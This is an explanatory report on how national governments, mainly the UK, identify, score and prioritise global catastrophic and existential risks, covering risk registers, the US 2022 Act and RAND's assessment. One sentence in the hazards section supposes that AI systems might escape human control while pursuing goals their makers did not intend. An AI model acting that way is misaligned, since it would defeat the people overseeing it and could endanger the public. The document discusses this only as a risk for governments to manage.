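# How national governments can govern existential and global catastrophic risks

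## What global catastrophic risks are and why governments find them hard

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being worldwide. Standard examples are nuclear war, a very deadly pandemic and a volcanic eruption large enough to cool the planet. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, such as through a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. People look to national governments for protection against both because governments run health services and armed forces, hold emergency stocks and regulate dangerous technologies. But governments developed their risk management methods for floods, storms and power cuts, and those methods work poorly for events that are far larger and may never have happened before.

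### Definitions and thresholds

Researchers disagree about how bad a disaster must be to count as a global catastrophe. Some set the threshold at millions of deaths. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, set it much higher, at the loss of at least 10 per cent of the world's population (now about 800 million people) or a change in humanity's future course, with recovery still possible. They concede that the 10 per cent figure is arbitrary. Other researchers prefer 25 per cent, together with severe disruption of critical global systems such as food supply, to distinguish catastrophes that have no historical precedent.

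Estimates used by Stauffer and colleagues put Covid-19 deaths at between 6 and 20 million, or around 0.1 per cent of the world's population. Covid-19 was therefore a global catastrophe under the looser definition, but its death toll was about 100 times too small to meet the stricter one. A government that takes Covid-19 as its worst case is preparing for something much smaller than many researchers have in mind.

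British and New Zealand policy papers more often use a wider term, extreme risk. In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a UK House of Lords select committee acknowledged that the term has no single accepted definition and wrote its own. Its definition covers high-impact events that would damage many aspects of society and compromise the government's strategic objectives, whether they strike globally, nationally or in one region. A severe solar storm that knocked out parts of the British electricity grid for weeks would qualify, even if most of the world recovered quickly. The committee included both chronic risks, such as antimicrobial resistance, which build up over years and weaken a society, and acute risks, such as a nuclear exchange, which strike as discrete events.

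### The usual hazards

Most lists of global catastrophic risks include pandemics. Stauffer and colleagues consider natural pandemics more likely but engineered ones potentially worse, because a designer could select a pathogen for rapid spread, virulence and vaccine resistance. Nuclear war would kill people first through blast, fire and radiation, and then through hunger, because smoke would block sunlight and harvests would fail. Stauffer and colleagues cite an estimate that this famine could kill up to 5 billion people. A volcanic eruption of magnitude 7 or above would also block sunlight, with aerosols instead of soot, and could reduce the food intake of 1 to 2.9 billion people. They put the chance of such an eruption at 1 in 6 per century.

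Extreme climate change acts largely by making other hazards worse, through crop failure, migration and conflict. Advanced AI could do harm if people misuse it, or if AI systems escape human control while pursuing goals that their makers did not intend. On misuse, the House of Lords' *Are we ready?* (2026) cites a warning from the head of the security service MI5 that AI is "supercharging" risks from cyber-attacks to biological weapons. Asteroid impact completes the usual list.

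No authoritative list of global catastrophic risks exists, and the contents of any list depend a good deal on who compiles it. Stauffer and colleagues asked experts which of the 302 hazards in a United Nations catalogue could escalate into a global catastrophe, and used 254 responses. They selected hazards by level of agreement. All 26 people who assessed international armed conflict thought it could escalate, compared with 38 of the 77 who assessed flash floods. The ten hazards with the most agreement included deadly pandemics, nuclear winter, harmful algal blooms and faults in internet-connected devices, but not asteroids. Climate change and AI had no entries in the catalogue, so respondents had to add them. Agreement among a few dozen specialists doesn't measure how likely a hazard is or how many people it would kill, so the results are more useful as a set of candidates than as a ranking.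 The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* has chapters on climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, military AI and asteroids, but none on natural pandemics or volcanoes.

### Why ordinary risk management fails on them

In ordinary risk management, officials list possible events, use past frequency to estimate how often each will occur, and base spending on that estimate and the damage each would cause. They correct the estimates after each event. This works fairly well for river floods because rivers flood often.

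Planners have few past global catastrophes to learn from, and no human extinctions, so they rely on the nearest event they know. A member of the 2021 committee described a UK example in the House of Lords (2023). The government had ranked a pandemic among its highest-priority security risks, and a senior official told the committee that other governments regarded the British risk assessment as a gold standard. But planners expected influenza, and they foresaw only up to 100 deaths from a coronavirus. By the time of the debate, COVID-19 had killed some 211,000 people in the UK.

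Elections encourage governments to plan for the short term. A magnitude 7 volcanic eruption, with odds of 1 in 6 per century, has a little under a 1 per cent chance of happening in any five-year term, so a minister who funds preparations will almost certainly leave office before they prove useful. David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman, who worked on risk communication at Cambridge, made this argument to the House of Lords committee in 2021. They added that the public may see preparing for a disaster that never happens as a waste. Research on elections can test this assumption about voters.

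Budget rules also discourage spending on prevention. Under the Green Book, the UK Treasury's guidance on appraising projects, officials convert future benefits into present values. A benefit B that arrives in t years counts as B/(1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate. At an illustrative rate of 3 per cent, a loss avoided in fifty years counts for about 23 per cent of the same loss avoided today. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, told the committee that this method does not suit insurance against rare disasters. The committee cited research that puts the benefits of disaster risk reduction at about four times the costs on average, so poor returns probably do not explain low spending. That average is a weak guide to global catastrophes, however, because it comes from studies of much more ordinary disasters.

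Much of the benefit of prevention also goes to people who have no vote in the country that pays. The UK has less than 1 per cent of the world's population, so if it paid to stop a pandemic at its source, more than 99 per cent of the people it protected would live elsewhere. Most of those who would benefit from preventing an existential catastrophe might not yet be born. Each government can hope that another will pay. Competition also discourages governments from acting alone, because a country that restricts dangerous research may lose the work to one with laxer rules.

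This argument is stronger against prevention than against preparation, because food reserves, hospital capacity and backup power mainly protect the citizens who fund them. Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk accept that global problems need global solutions, but argue that these risks are so severe that each government still has a responsibility to its own citizens.

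The division of government into departments also makes these risks hard to manage. The solar storm that the 2021 committee described would damage the grid and disable satellite navigation, and with it the emergency services' communications, air traffic and rail signalling. Each of these has its own officials and budget. British reviewers call an emergency "whole-system" when its effects reach too many sectors for any single department to manage. Poor coordination can make a disaster worse. Stauffer and colleagues cite the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, where communication failures among regulators, the plant's operator and the Japanese government aggravated the crisis.

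Finally, nobody knows the probabilities with any confidence. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a billion people, and expert estimates of its yearly probability run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The expected toll would then range from 10,000 to 1 million deaths a year. The higher figure would put the risk near the top of a national list, while the lower one might leave it off, and officials cannot wait for more data to decide. In practice, this uncertainty tends to make governments less likely to act. The 2021 committee found that the UK's process was biased against unlikely risks with very high impact, a bias that leaves gaps in national risk registers.

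### How people in the field explain the neglect

Which remedies would work depends on why governments neglect these risks. Modest reforms could help a lot if the neglect is closer to an oversight by busy people, but a better risk register will achieve little if elections and rivalry between states cause most of it.

Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, tried to tell the two apart by interviewing 16 people whose work touched on the governance of AI or biotechnology. Some were civil servants in the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked for companies or civil society groups. The researchers started with trusted contacts and organisations, then followed referrals. The interviews took place from late 2019 through 2020 and lasted 30 to 80 minutes each. They followed a set of open questions about the dangers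 of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, the quality of current governance and the obstacles to improving it. Nathan and Hyams then coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes, without setting out to test a hypothesis.

Interviewees widely doubted that existing arrangements would work. In early 2020, a United Nations policy lead on health security said of pandemics that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". Several interviewees thought governments would change course only after a disaster, and in late 2019 one government adviser predicted this for pandemic preparedness.

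The interviews gave some support to both explanations. A senior epidemiologist said public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because budget holders treat emergencies as freak events. Others said member states guard their control over United Nations bodies. Yet the interviewees resisted the idea that power politics explained everything. One compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who have little room to think beyond the next task.

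Many interviewees believed that a well-placed official could make a difference, often by choosing the right words. Health ministries ask for money for "preparedness", which finance ministries have no standard way to define. One interviewee thought that talk of global catastrophic risk scared senior leaders and recommended "tail end risk mitigation" instead. Another described helping a congressional staffer make a small change to the wording of a directive, which released a significant sum for research on the ethics of one such risk. For new mechanisms, interviewees looked mainly outside government, to professional norms, research incentives and investors. They did not bring up commissioners for future generations on their own, although the idea is popular in the academic literature.

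Nathan and Hyams conclude that some neglect is unintended and that people inside existing institutions can correct it. They attribute the rest to economic and military competition and to electoral pressure, so reformers have to explain how they will deal with the underlying interests. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Nathan and Hyams do not claim that their 16 interviews support general statements about policymakers, and recruitment through contacts may have favoured people already sympathetic to the subject. They did not set out to sample elected ministers or treasury officials, whose incentives matter most to the argument. The interviewees named no new obstacle at the level of the individual, perhaps because they were describing their own work.

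### The tasks a government has to complete

A government that wants to overcome this neglect has to take several steps in order. It has to identify the risks, usually in a national risk assessment, an internal and often classified comparison of the dangers facing the country. It has to rank them, so that money and attention go where they matter most. It then assigns each one to a risk owner, a named body or person answerable for seeing that someone assesses the risk, reduces it and prepares for it. Ministers have to answer for the results, or the owner's duties will lose out to more urgent business. Central and independent institutions have to supply expertise and institutional memory that outlast a single government. Only after these steps does the government make plans, provide funding, build stockpiles and train people. Finally, someone with the standing to challenge the risk owner has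 to check that the plans and capabilities exist and work, which officials call assurance.

A government can succeed at one stage of managing a risk and still fail at the next. The UK had ranked pandemics near the top of its list of risks for a decade before Covid-19, and had rehearsed for them. The public inquiry still found a flawed approach to risk assessment and a failure to learn fully from past exercises and outbreaks, according to a summary by REHIS, Scotland's professional body for environmental health.

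### What the evidence on good practice is worth

No modern government has been through a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, so nobody can measure which arrangements save lives in one. Claims about best practice rest on audits, comparisons between countries, expert proposals and inquiries into smaller disasters.

Inquiries give the most detailed account of how a system behaved under strain. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Resilience and preparedness (Module 1) Report* (2024), the first from the independent public inquiry chaired by Baroness Hallett, examines the state of the country's planning before the pandemic. The inquiry disclosed 18,000 documents to the main participants before the first hearing, and Hallett heard evidence from politicians, civil servants, scientists and bereaved relatives. The report is good evidence of what went wrong but weaker evidence for remedies, because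 its ten recommendations, including a new statutory body for whole-system emergencies, are inferred with hindsight from one country's failure in one disaster.

Parliamentary committees cover more risks in less depth. The 2021 report came from the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, which the House appointed in October 2020 to examine how the UK assesses and plans for disruptive national hazards. It received 99 written submissions and heard 85 witnesses. Its members also had the rare advantage of reading a restricted version of the national risk assessment, but they could not discuss the contents in public, and outsiders cannot check their verdict on it. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee, under Baroness Coussins, examined national and local resilience and published the 2026 report on 16 November. Its members judged the government complacent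 and the country underprepared. They focused largely on hostile states, cyber-attacks and supply chains, so their findings are relevant to global catastrophes mainly as evidence of the country's general capacity to cope. Both committees relied heavily on the opinions of witnesses.

Auditors can assess departments before a disaster and apply the same criteria to each, which protects them from hindsight bias. They can check whether a plan exists, has money and staff, and has been tested in an exercise, but they cannot observe how it would work in an event many times worse than any exercise.

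Comparing countries can show officials options they may not have considered, but it is a poor way to find out which option works best, because there are few countries and they differ in size, wealth, geography and luck. A country's reputation is a particularly bad guide to what works. The Cambridge researchers, too, ranked the UK ahead of its peers in national risk assessment, even though the UK's assessment had estimated that a coronavirus would kill no more than 100 people.

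Experts have made many proposals; the Cambridge centre alone offered governments 59 options for understanding these risks better. Most proposals base a remedy on a plausible account of why governments fail, but few or no governments have tried that remedy. The proposals often come from people with a professional stake in the subject. They may still be the best evidence available for hazards with no precedent.

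## Identifying catastrophic risks in a national assessment

Governments use a list of risks to decide which to prioritise, who is responsible for each and what to fund, so a hazard that officials leave off the list will probably be left out of all three decisions. Because no government can assess every hazard, officials have to choose which ones to examine, how far ahead to look and how severe a version of each to consider. These choices can exclude a global catastrophe before anyone has estimated its probability.

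### How the UK draws up its list

The UK government keeps an internal, classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. Officials identify candidate risks by consulting the UK and devolved governments, scientists, independent experts and practitioners, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). A lead government department, usually the one that deals with the subject day to day, is responsible for each risk and assesses it using a common method.

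An older version of that method, which looked only two years ahead, shows in more detail how a new risk was added. A department submitted a written case, citing evidence, to a steering group from across government. The group asked whether the risk would have consequences that no listed risk had, and whether it was much more likely than listed risks with similar consequences. Accidents and natural hazards needed a probability of at least about 1 in 100,000 a year. For attacks, there had to be credible evidence that someone had the intent and ability to carry one out, and that the country was vulnerable.

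The group could set a risk aside for later review if it was too improbable, too mild to concern central government or too similar to a more likely risk, or if there wasn't enough evidence to assess it. Setting risks aside for lack of evidence is sensible for minor hazards, but it counts against unprecedented ones, which always lack evidence.

Once a risk is on the list, the department turns it into a reasonable worst-case scenario, the most severe version that planners consider plausible after ruling out highly unlikely extremes. In the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025), for example, "severe space weather" means a solar storm about as strong as the one in 1859, lasting one to two weeks. Planners need this kind of detail to see that some areas would depend on mobile generators for months while engineers replaced damaged transformers. But one scenario has to represent every version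 of a hazard, and the extremes that planners rule out are often the ones that would be global catastrophes.

The department then estimates how likely the scenario is and how much harm it would do. It looks five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards but only two for malicious threats, because malicious threats change faster. Independently chaired panels of specialists from industry, charities and universities challenge the results. The 2025 register lists five tasks for these experts, including adding information, pointing out uncertainty and resolving inconsistent scores. All five concern risks that a department has already submitted, so the panels mainly improve existing entries. Outsiders can suggest new risks during the earlier consultation.

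Finally, the government publishes the register, which groups some sensitive risks together and leaves others out. Officials now update the classified assessment on a rolling basis. The Cabinet Office is also reviewing the method, partly so that departments can consider several scenarios for a risk, and will start applying the lessons in 2027.

### What the July 2026 register covers

The UK's current National Risk Register came out on 14 July 2026. It contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), for a total of 95, up from 89 in 2025. The government counts seven new risks, including cyber-attacks on data centres and water systems, interference in the democratic process, accidental damage to the gas transmission network and severe disruption to the criminal justice system. Another new risk, "digital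 resilience failure", draws on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. It could shut down communications, emergency services, transport and financial systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) explains that officials removed the risk of disruption to Russian gas supplies because the UK now relies less on them.

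All of these would be serious national emergencies, but none is a typical global catastrophic risk. Coverage of the usual global hazards is uneven, with the pandemic entry the strongest. Its scenario is an unknown pathogen, "disease X", that causes symptoms in up to half the population. The government puts the chance of this at 5 to 25 per cent over five years.

In the 2025 edition of the UK's public risk register, the nuclear war scenario was a miscalculation that led to a limited exchange between two states other than the UK and its allies. A separate scenario for a nuclear attack on the UK was too sensitive to publish. The volcano scenario was an ash cloud that severely disrupted flights for up to 15 days. An eruption of magnitude 7 or more, large enough to devastate much of the northern hemisphere, appeared only as a less likely "variation". The register had no entry for asteroids.

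### How other countries compare

Governments put different bodies in charge of the assessment. In New Zealand, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet is responsible for the National Risk Register and accepts that the register cannot capture every major risk. The government has also published a table of national risks and the agencies that deal with them. In Norway and Switzerland, civil protection agencies do the assessment and publish the results. The Dutch government relies on a network of research institutes and public bodies, coordinated by the national public health institute, and publishes the network's analysis. Public Safety Canada, a federal department, published its first National Risk Profile in 2023, which covers earthquakes, wildfires and floods.

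None of these arrangements seems to have brought global catastrophes into the assessment. Boyd and Wilson, two New Zealand researchers, analysed five national risk assessments for a 2023 paper in the journal *Risk Analysis* and compared their results with Kevin Kohler's study of nine. They report that each assessment included few global catastrophic risks, if any. The Norwegian assessors wrote that a large volcanic eruption could "cool the earth by several degrees", but did not discuss the global effects.

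Time horizons were also short, often less than five years. Dutch and British analysts estimate likelihood over five years, while the Swiss have given yearly odds for some hazards. The European Commission recommends looking at least 25 to 35 years ahead. It also recommends including any risk, however rare, whose impact is likely to exceed 0.6 per cent of gross national income, a threshold any global catastrophe would pass.

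According to Boyd and Wilson, neither the British nor the Swiss assessment mentioned the chance of a magnitude 7 eruption elsewhere in the world. Some countries will have revised their assessments since 2023, and the UK's 2025 register at least describes such an eruption.

Boyd and Wilson regard the omission of existential risks from national assessments as a critical error. By their estimates, several of these risks have a higher expected death toll than any hazard that governments usually list, even over a single year and counting only people alive today. Governments would therefore not need to put special weight on future generations to include them. One objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. Boyd and Wilson reply that officials already accept very uncertain figures for other hazards. The Swiss assessment of 2015 put the odds of a solar storm of a certain strength at 1 in 80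 a year, and the 2020 edition put them at 1 in 1,700. This reply shows that governments are inconsistent, but not that the estimates for existential risks are good enough to use.

### The United States: assessment by act of Congress

The US Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risk in 2022. Supporters argued in Breaking Defense, a defence news site, that federal agencies handled these dangers separately and that nobody had ever assessed them together for the whole government. ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) records that the original Senate bill, introduced in June 2022, required the president to set up an interagency committee. Congress passed an altered version that December as part of the annual defence authorisation act, making the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) responsible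 for coordinating the assessment.

The Act defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide, and an existential risk as the potential for human extinction (Pielke 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). The definition of existential risk is narrower than the one researchers usually use, because it leaves out a permanent collapse. The Act requires an assessment of both kinds of risk over the next 30 years, with a first report to Congress within a year and another every ten years. It also requires a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe.

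The assessment for the US Department of Homeland Security and FEMA was done by a research centre that RAND, a non-profit research organisation, runs for the department. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers six hazards. Different researchers studied each hazard, reviewing what was already known about its likelihood and consequences, the causes of the risk and whether it would change over the next decade. They also judged the quality of the evidence and listed ways to reduce the risk. They chose not to focus on probabilities, and gave estimates only where they thought it feasible.

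| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Clear that such eruptions happen; limited on when, where and with what global effects |
| Asteroid or comet | Country-sized devastation about every 100,000 years; global devastation about every 10 million | Geological record and astronomical observations |
| Climate change | Less than 1 per cent for warming above 4°C | Robust for temperatures in the near term; uncertain for later decades and tipping points |
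| Pandemic | No figure; human behaviour makes one more likely | Strong for natural pandemics; little for laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80 per cent | Good on direct effects; less certain on indirect ones |
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

Willis and colleagues concluded that global catastrophic risk had been increasing and would probably continue to over the next decade. They expected the risk from volcanoes and asteroids to stay the same or fall. The other four risks appeared to be growing because of human activity, although the uncertainty about AI was too great to say by how much. Some stable hazards, such as asteroids, have much better evidence than some hazards that people may be making more dangerous, such as engineered pathogens. A government that admits only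 well-evidenced hazards to its national assessment will tend to leave out those that may be growing.

This problem affects the recommendations too. Willis and colleagues advise governments to plan for a risk when adequate evidence supports its assessment. Officials who followed only this advice might plan for asteroids and put off planning for engineered pandemics. Willis and colleagues also recommend more research to reduce the uncertainty, and planning methods that can cope with the uncertainty that remains. The last recommendation seems the most important, because the range for nuclear war is so wide that a few more years of study are unlikely to settle it.

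The law got researchers to examine all six hazards together and in public, which ordinary national assessments had not done. But the results do not necessarily represent the department's opinion or policy, and an outside report does not commit any agency to act. In March 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on state and local preparedness that called for a US national risk register within 240 days. The order concerns natural and malicious risks to national infrastructure and its users, so a register that followed it would be closer in scope to the British one than to the 2022 Act.

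### Short horizons

The chance of a magnitude 7 eruption rises to about 5 per cent if the assessment covers thirty years instead of five, so a longer horizon makes rare hazards look much less remote. But estimates for other risks, such as cyber-attacks, become less reliable that far ahead. A government could avoid this problem by using different horizons for different hazards, as the UK does on a small scale with its two-year and five-year limits. It could also keep its ordinary assessment unchanged and add a separate long-range one, as Congress did.

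The UK has followed the second course for slow-moving risks. It stopped assessing chronic risks alongside acute ones, such as floods, on a five-year scale. In July 2025 the government published its *Chronic risks analysis*, which covers 26 medium-to-long-term risks in seven themes, including climate change, biodiversity loss, antimicrobial resistance and the effects of AI. Officials decided that estimates of probability and impact suit such risks poorly, so they instead explore how trends might develop and affect each other.

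Assessing chronic risks separately requires staff for a second process and somewhat weakens the connection between the chronic and acute lists. To limit this separation, the Cabinet Office requires departments to show how chronic risks affect acute ones whenever they update the main assessment. A separate analysis of chronic risks also doesn't help with catastrophes that are both sudden and rare. A supereruption is too abrupt for the chronic list and too unlikely within five years to rank high on the acute one.

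Horizon scanning is meant to catch risks before they are ready for a formal assessment. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), published by BCI, a professional body for business continuity, describes it as the systematic monitoring of political, economic, social, technological, environmental and security developments. Staff collect early signs of change, discard most of them and pass the few that look serious to the people who assess risks. Scanning costs less than a full assessment, but it produces many false alarms, and someone has to decide when a weak signal justifies adding a risk to the assessment.

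People who scan for threats can also be too influenced by recent news. When the BCI asked practitioners about their main concerns for the next five to ten years, cyber security, climate and AI came top. Only 3.4 per cent named pandemics or similar disease, within a few years of Covid-19 and while the government was ranking pandemics among the worst risks facing the country. These practitioners mostly protect organisations from disruption, so their answers may differ from those of government analysts.

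### Reliance on past events

Governments often add risks to their registers after something has gone wrong. The UK added a digital failure risk after the 2024 outage, and its 2026 power cut scenario draws on the 2025 blackout across much of Spain and Portugal. The storm scenario in its 2025 register combines the storms of October 1987 and January 1990. Basing scenarios on past events keeps planning realistic and works well enough for storms, but it limits planners to what they have seen.

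British planners, who had prepared for influenza, underestimated the danger of a pandemic, as did planners elsewhere. According to Kohler's study, Covid-19 exceeded the most severe pandemic scenario in most national risk assessments, although it killed fewer than 0.6 per cent of the people it infected. Another disease could be as contagious and several times deadlier, and many assessments had no scenario close to that.

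Planners can use older history, as they do with the solar storm of 1859, or build scenarios from the features of a hazard. In pandemic planning, the UK government now considers all five routes by which a disease can spread, without specifying a pathogen. The plans might then cover more diseases, but they are vaguer. Officials can stockpile antivirals for influenza, for example, but nobody knows which drug would treat "disease X", a disease not yet identified. Assessing several scenarios for each risk would keep more of the detail, though it would take departments and expert panels several times as much work.

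Outside experts can help when a risk has no precedent, because they can reason about it from physics or biology. But they have blind spots, and their judgements about such risks can differ enormously, as with the estimates for nuclear war.

### Secrecy

Governments have good reasons to keep some assessments secret. An account of how to disable the electricity grid would help an attacker, and companies will share less about their weaknesses if rivals can read the assessment. But outsiders cannot point out hazards missing from an assessment they cannot read. Boyd and Wilson found that most national assessments involve little public consultation, and they propose an open online tool where experts and the public could debate what to include, what period to cover and what assumptions to make.

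The British government has taken two smaller steps. It aims to make the public register "transparent by default", and it has brought in external experts to examine the classified assessment. These experts can see the full assessment, but they need security clearance and cannot publish what they find. Publishing a register also helps only if people know it exists. Boyd and Wilson point to evidence that even local authorities, who are among the intended readers, are often unaware of these documents.

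The case for secrecy also varies a lot between hazards. No enemy can use an assessment of asteroids or volcanoes to cause an impact or an eruption, though details of the country's weak points might need protection. RAND's report also covered nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and the US government released it publicly. A government could therefore publish most of its work on global catastrophes and withhold only the details of particular attacks and defences.

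### Disasters that begin abroad

In the UK, departments score mainly the domestic effects of a risk, even when it occurs overseas. This is reasonable for a national assessment, but officials can easily underestimate how much a distant disaster would affect the UK. The 2025 scenario for a nuclear exchange between two other states lists harm to British citizens in the region, losses for businesses, migration and community tensions. It does not mention the worldwide famine that could follow. For a volcanic eruption, the listed measures are ash forecasts and consular help for stranded travellers, which would do little after an eruption that disrupted food supplies across the hemisphere.

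One remedy is to start from vulnerabilities rather than events. Analysts list what the country cannot do without, such as imported food, electricity and satellite timing, and ask how it might lose them. Nuclear winter, a supereruption and a large asteroid would then all appear as causes of a worldwide food shortage, and planners could prepare for that shortage without knowing which event would come first.

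This approach also makes it easier to consider several events at once, which an assessment cannot do if it scores them one at a time. For example, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, asked in its comments on the 2023 register what would happen if an attack on a NATO member coincided with cyber-attacks on the British grid and phone networks and the release of a biological agent in London.

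The UK already does part of this. Officials use the national assessment to identify consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services, and build general capabilities to deal with them. However, they derive these consequences from the scenarios in the assessment, so if no scenario includes a global harvest failure, the general capabilities may not include feeding the country through one. The government came closer to starting from a vulnerability in its recent assessment of global biodiversity loss. That assessment combined scientific evidence, expert judgement and security analysis to find out how collapsing ecosystems could harm the UK. The government has since commissioned a three-year research programme on indicators and early warning.

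Vulnerability analysis has its own drawbacks. It gives little indication of how likely a loss is, so ministers cannot easily weigh the loss against other demands on the budget. It also directs attention to preparation more than prevention. A food reserve would help after a nuclear war or a volcanic eruption, but diplomats can reduce the chance of nuclear war only if someone has studied how such a war might start.

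### Hazards that no department proposes

Officials tend to put forward the risks they already deal with, so a hazard that cuts across several departments, or falls outside all of them, may have nobody to make the case for it. Even a hazard that officials have recognised can lack a responsible agency. An older table of national risks from the New Zealand Cabinet Office describes the damage that space weather could do, but lists the responsible agency as "To be confirmed".

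Low probability doesn't fully explain such gaps. RAND puts the yearly probability of a supereruption at nearly 7 in 100,000, well above the minimum in the older British method. It puts that of an asteroid large enough to cause global devastation at about 1 in 10 million, far below the minimum. The British volcano scenario, which describes delayed flights and stranded passengers, suggests that the gaps also come from how responsibilities are divided among departments. A department responsible for aviation will naturally ask what an eruption would do to aircraft, but no department has an equally direct reason to ask what it would do to the world's harvests.

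A legislature can name hazards in law, as the 2022 Act did, so that officials have to assess them whether or not anyone volunteers. But lawmakers can only name the dangers they know about, and a fast-moving technology could change completely in the ten years between reports. Experts outside government can propose risks more often, but their lists depend on who is asked, and every extra proposal takes up staff time.

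A threshold like the European Commission's would leave less to discretion, because the assessment would include every hazard above a certain level of harm, however rare. Boyd and Wilson favour this kind of broad inclusion, arguing that a government can only decide whether a risk deserves priority after assessing it. Someone would still have to estimate the harm first, and for a hazard that no department is responsible for, the central team running the assessment would need the staff and expertise to make that estimate.

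## Comparing risks and deciding which come first

Once officials have a list of risks, they need a way to compare hazards as different as a flood, a cyber-attack and a pandemic. Most governments estimate how likely each risk is and how much harm it would do, then convert both estimates into scores on common scales. However, an event far smaller than a global catastrophe would usually already get the top score for harm. Researchers also disagree about whether likelihood and harm should determine which risks come first.

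### The British scales and matrix

The UK's register has five levels of likelihood and five of impact. The likelihood bands and impact labels below come from the UK Government's guide to the 2026 edition, and the figures for deaths and costs come from the 2025 edition. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a "moderate" impact in the 2026 edition still means up to 200 deaths and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds, so the impact bands do not seem to have changed.

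| Score | Likelihood | Impact label | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The likelihood score is the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the assessment period. For attacks, analysts weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the target's vulnerability and turn the result into a percentage, so that they can compare attacks and accidents on the same scale.

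Departments score each scenario's impact from 0 to 5 on seven kinds of harm: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the environment and international relations. They then combine the seven scores into one. For the UK Government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, an older version of the register, officials averaged five such scores, so a disaster that scored 5 for deaths and 0 for everything else would have had an overall impact of 1. Under the 2026 method, the most severe consequences drive the overall score, which should largely remove this problem.

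Officials then place each risk on a grid according to its scores for likelihood and impact. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) uses logarithmic scales for both, so each step up multiplies the quantity instead of adding to it. Each likelihood band covers chances about five times higher than the band below. Logarithmic scales let one small chart show risks as different in size as a rail accident and a pandemic.

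The drawback is that one cell can contain very different risks. In the 2026 matrix, the "disease X" pandemic shares a cell with a failure of drinking water supplies. A nuclear exchange between two other countries is in the same cell as coastal, river and surface-water flooding, all with a likelihood of 1 to 5 per cent and an impact one level below catastrophic. Scores can also change greatly in a short time. The failure of drinking water supplies was rated "minor" in the 2025 edition and is now "catastrophic", because further analysis indicated much greater disruption to essential services.

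### A worked example

Suppose a country of about 70 million people faces a flood, a pandemic and a global catastrophe. All the numbers in this example are invented. The expected deaths for each event are its chance of happening multiplied by the number of people it would kill in the country. The scores use the British bands.

| Risk | Chance over five years | Deaths | Expected deaths | Likelihood score | Impact score | Scores multiplied |
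|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 20% | 50 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Pandemic | 2% | 200,000 | 4,000 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Global catastrophe | 0.1% | 30 million | 30,000 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The catastrophe has 3,000 times as many expected deaths as the flood but scores less than half as high, partly because the top impact band has no upper limit, so 1,001 deaths and 30 million deaths both score 5.

To get the order right, a government would have to extend the scale upwards and add the scores instead of multiplying them. If the bands continued upwards, each five times the last, 200,000 deaths would score 8 and 30 million would score 11. Multiplying would then give 12 for the flood, 24 for the pandemic and 11 for the catastrophe, which would still come last. The scores have to be added because the scales are logarithmic, and log(p × d) = log p + log d, where p is the chance and d the number of deaths.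 On the longer scale, the sums are 7, 11 and 12, the same order as the expected deaths. On the existing scale they are 7, 8 and 6, which still puts the catastrophe last.

The bottom likelihood band has the opposite fault of having no lower limit, so a catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 chance over five years gets the same score of 1 as one with a 1 in 2 million chance. A government that extended only the impact scale would therefore rank some extremely unlikely events too high.

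### Which assessments multiply their scores

The British government's 2026 guide lists the most significant risks in its register "based on likelihood and impact", but it gives no formula, and the government does not multiply the scores. An older version of the method divided the matrix of likelihood and impact into coloured zones. Risks in the red zone were likely to need their own plans, milder risks could rely on general plans, and officials decided case by case how to handle severe but unlikely risks.

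Hospitals, companies and public bodies commonly multiply likelihood by impact in their internal risk registers, using a five-by-five grid that gives scores from 1 to 25. The reversal in the example applies to those registers and to anyone who multiplies the published British scores. Whether or not the scores are multiplied, a planner looking at the matrix cannot tell 200,000 deaths from 30 million, because the top impact category has no upper limit.

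The Swiss and Dutch assessments also plot likelihood against harm, and both put different kinds of harm on a common scale. Swiss analysts convert deaths, environmental damage and other harms into sums of money and add them up. Dutch analysts grade each scenario against criteria based on national interests, such as physical safety and economic security, and then combine the grades. Both methods require someone to decide how much one kind of harm counts against another, but the Swiss method makes that decision easy to see and dispute because it values each harm in francs.

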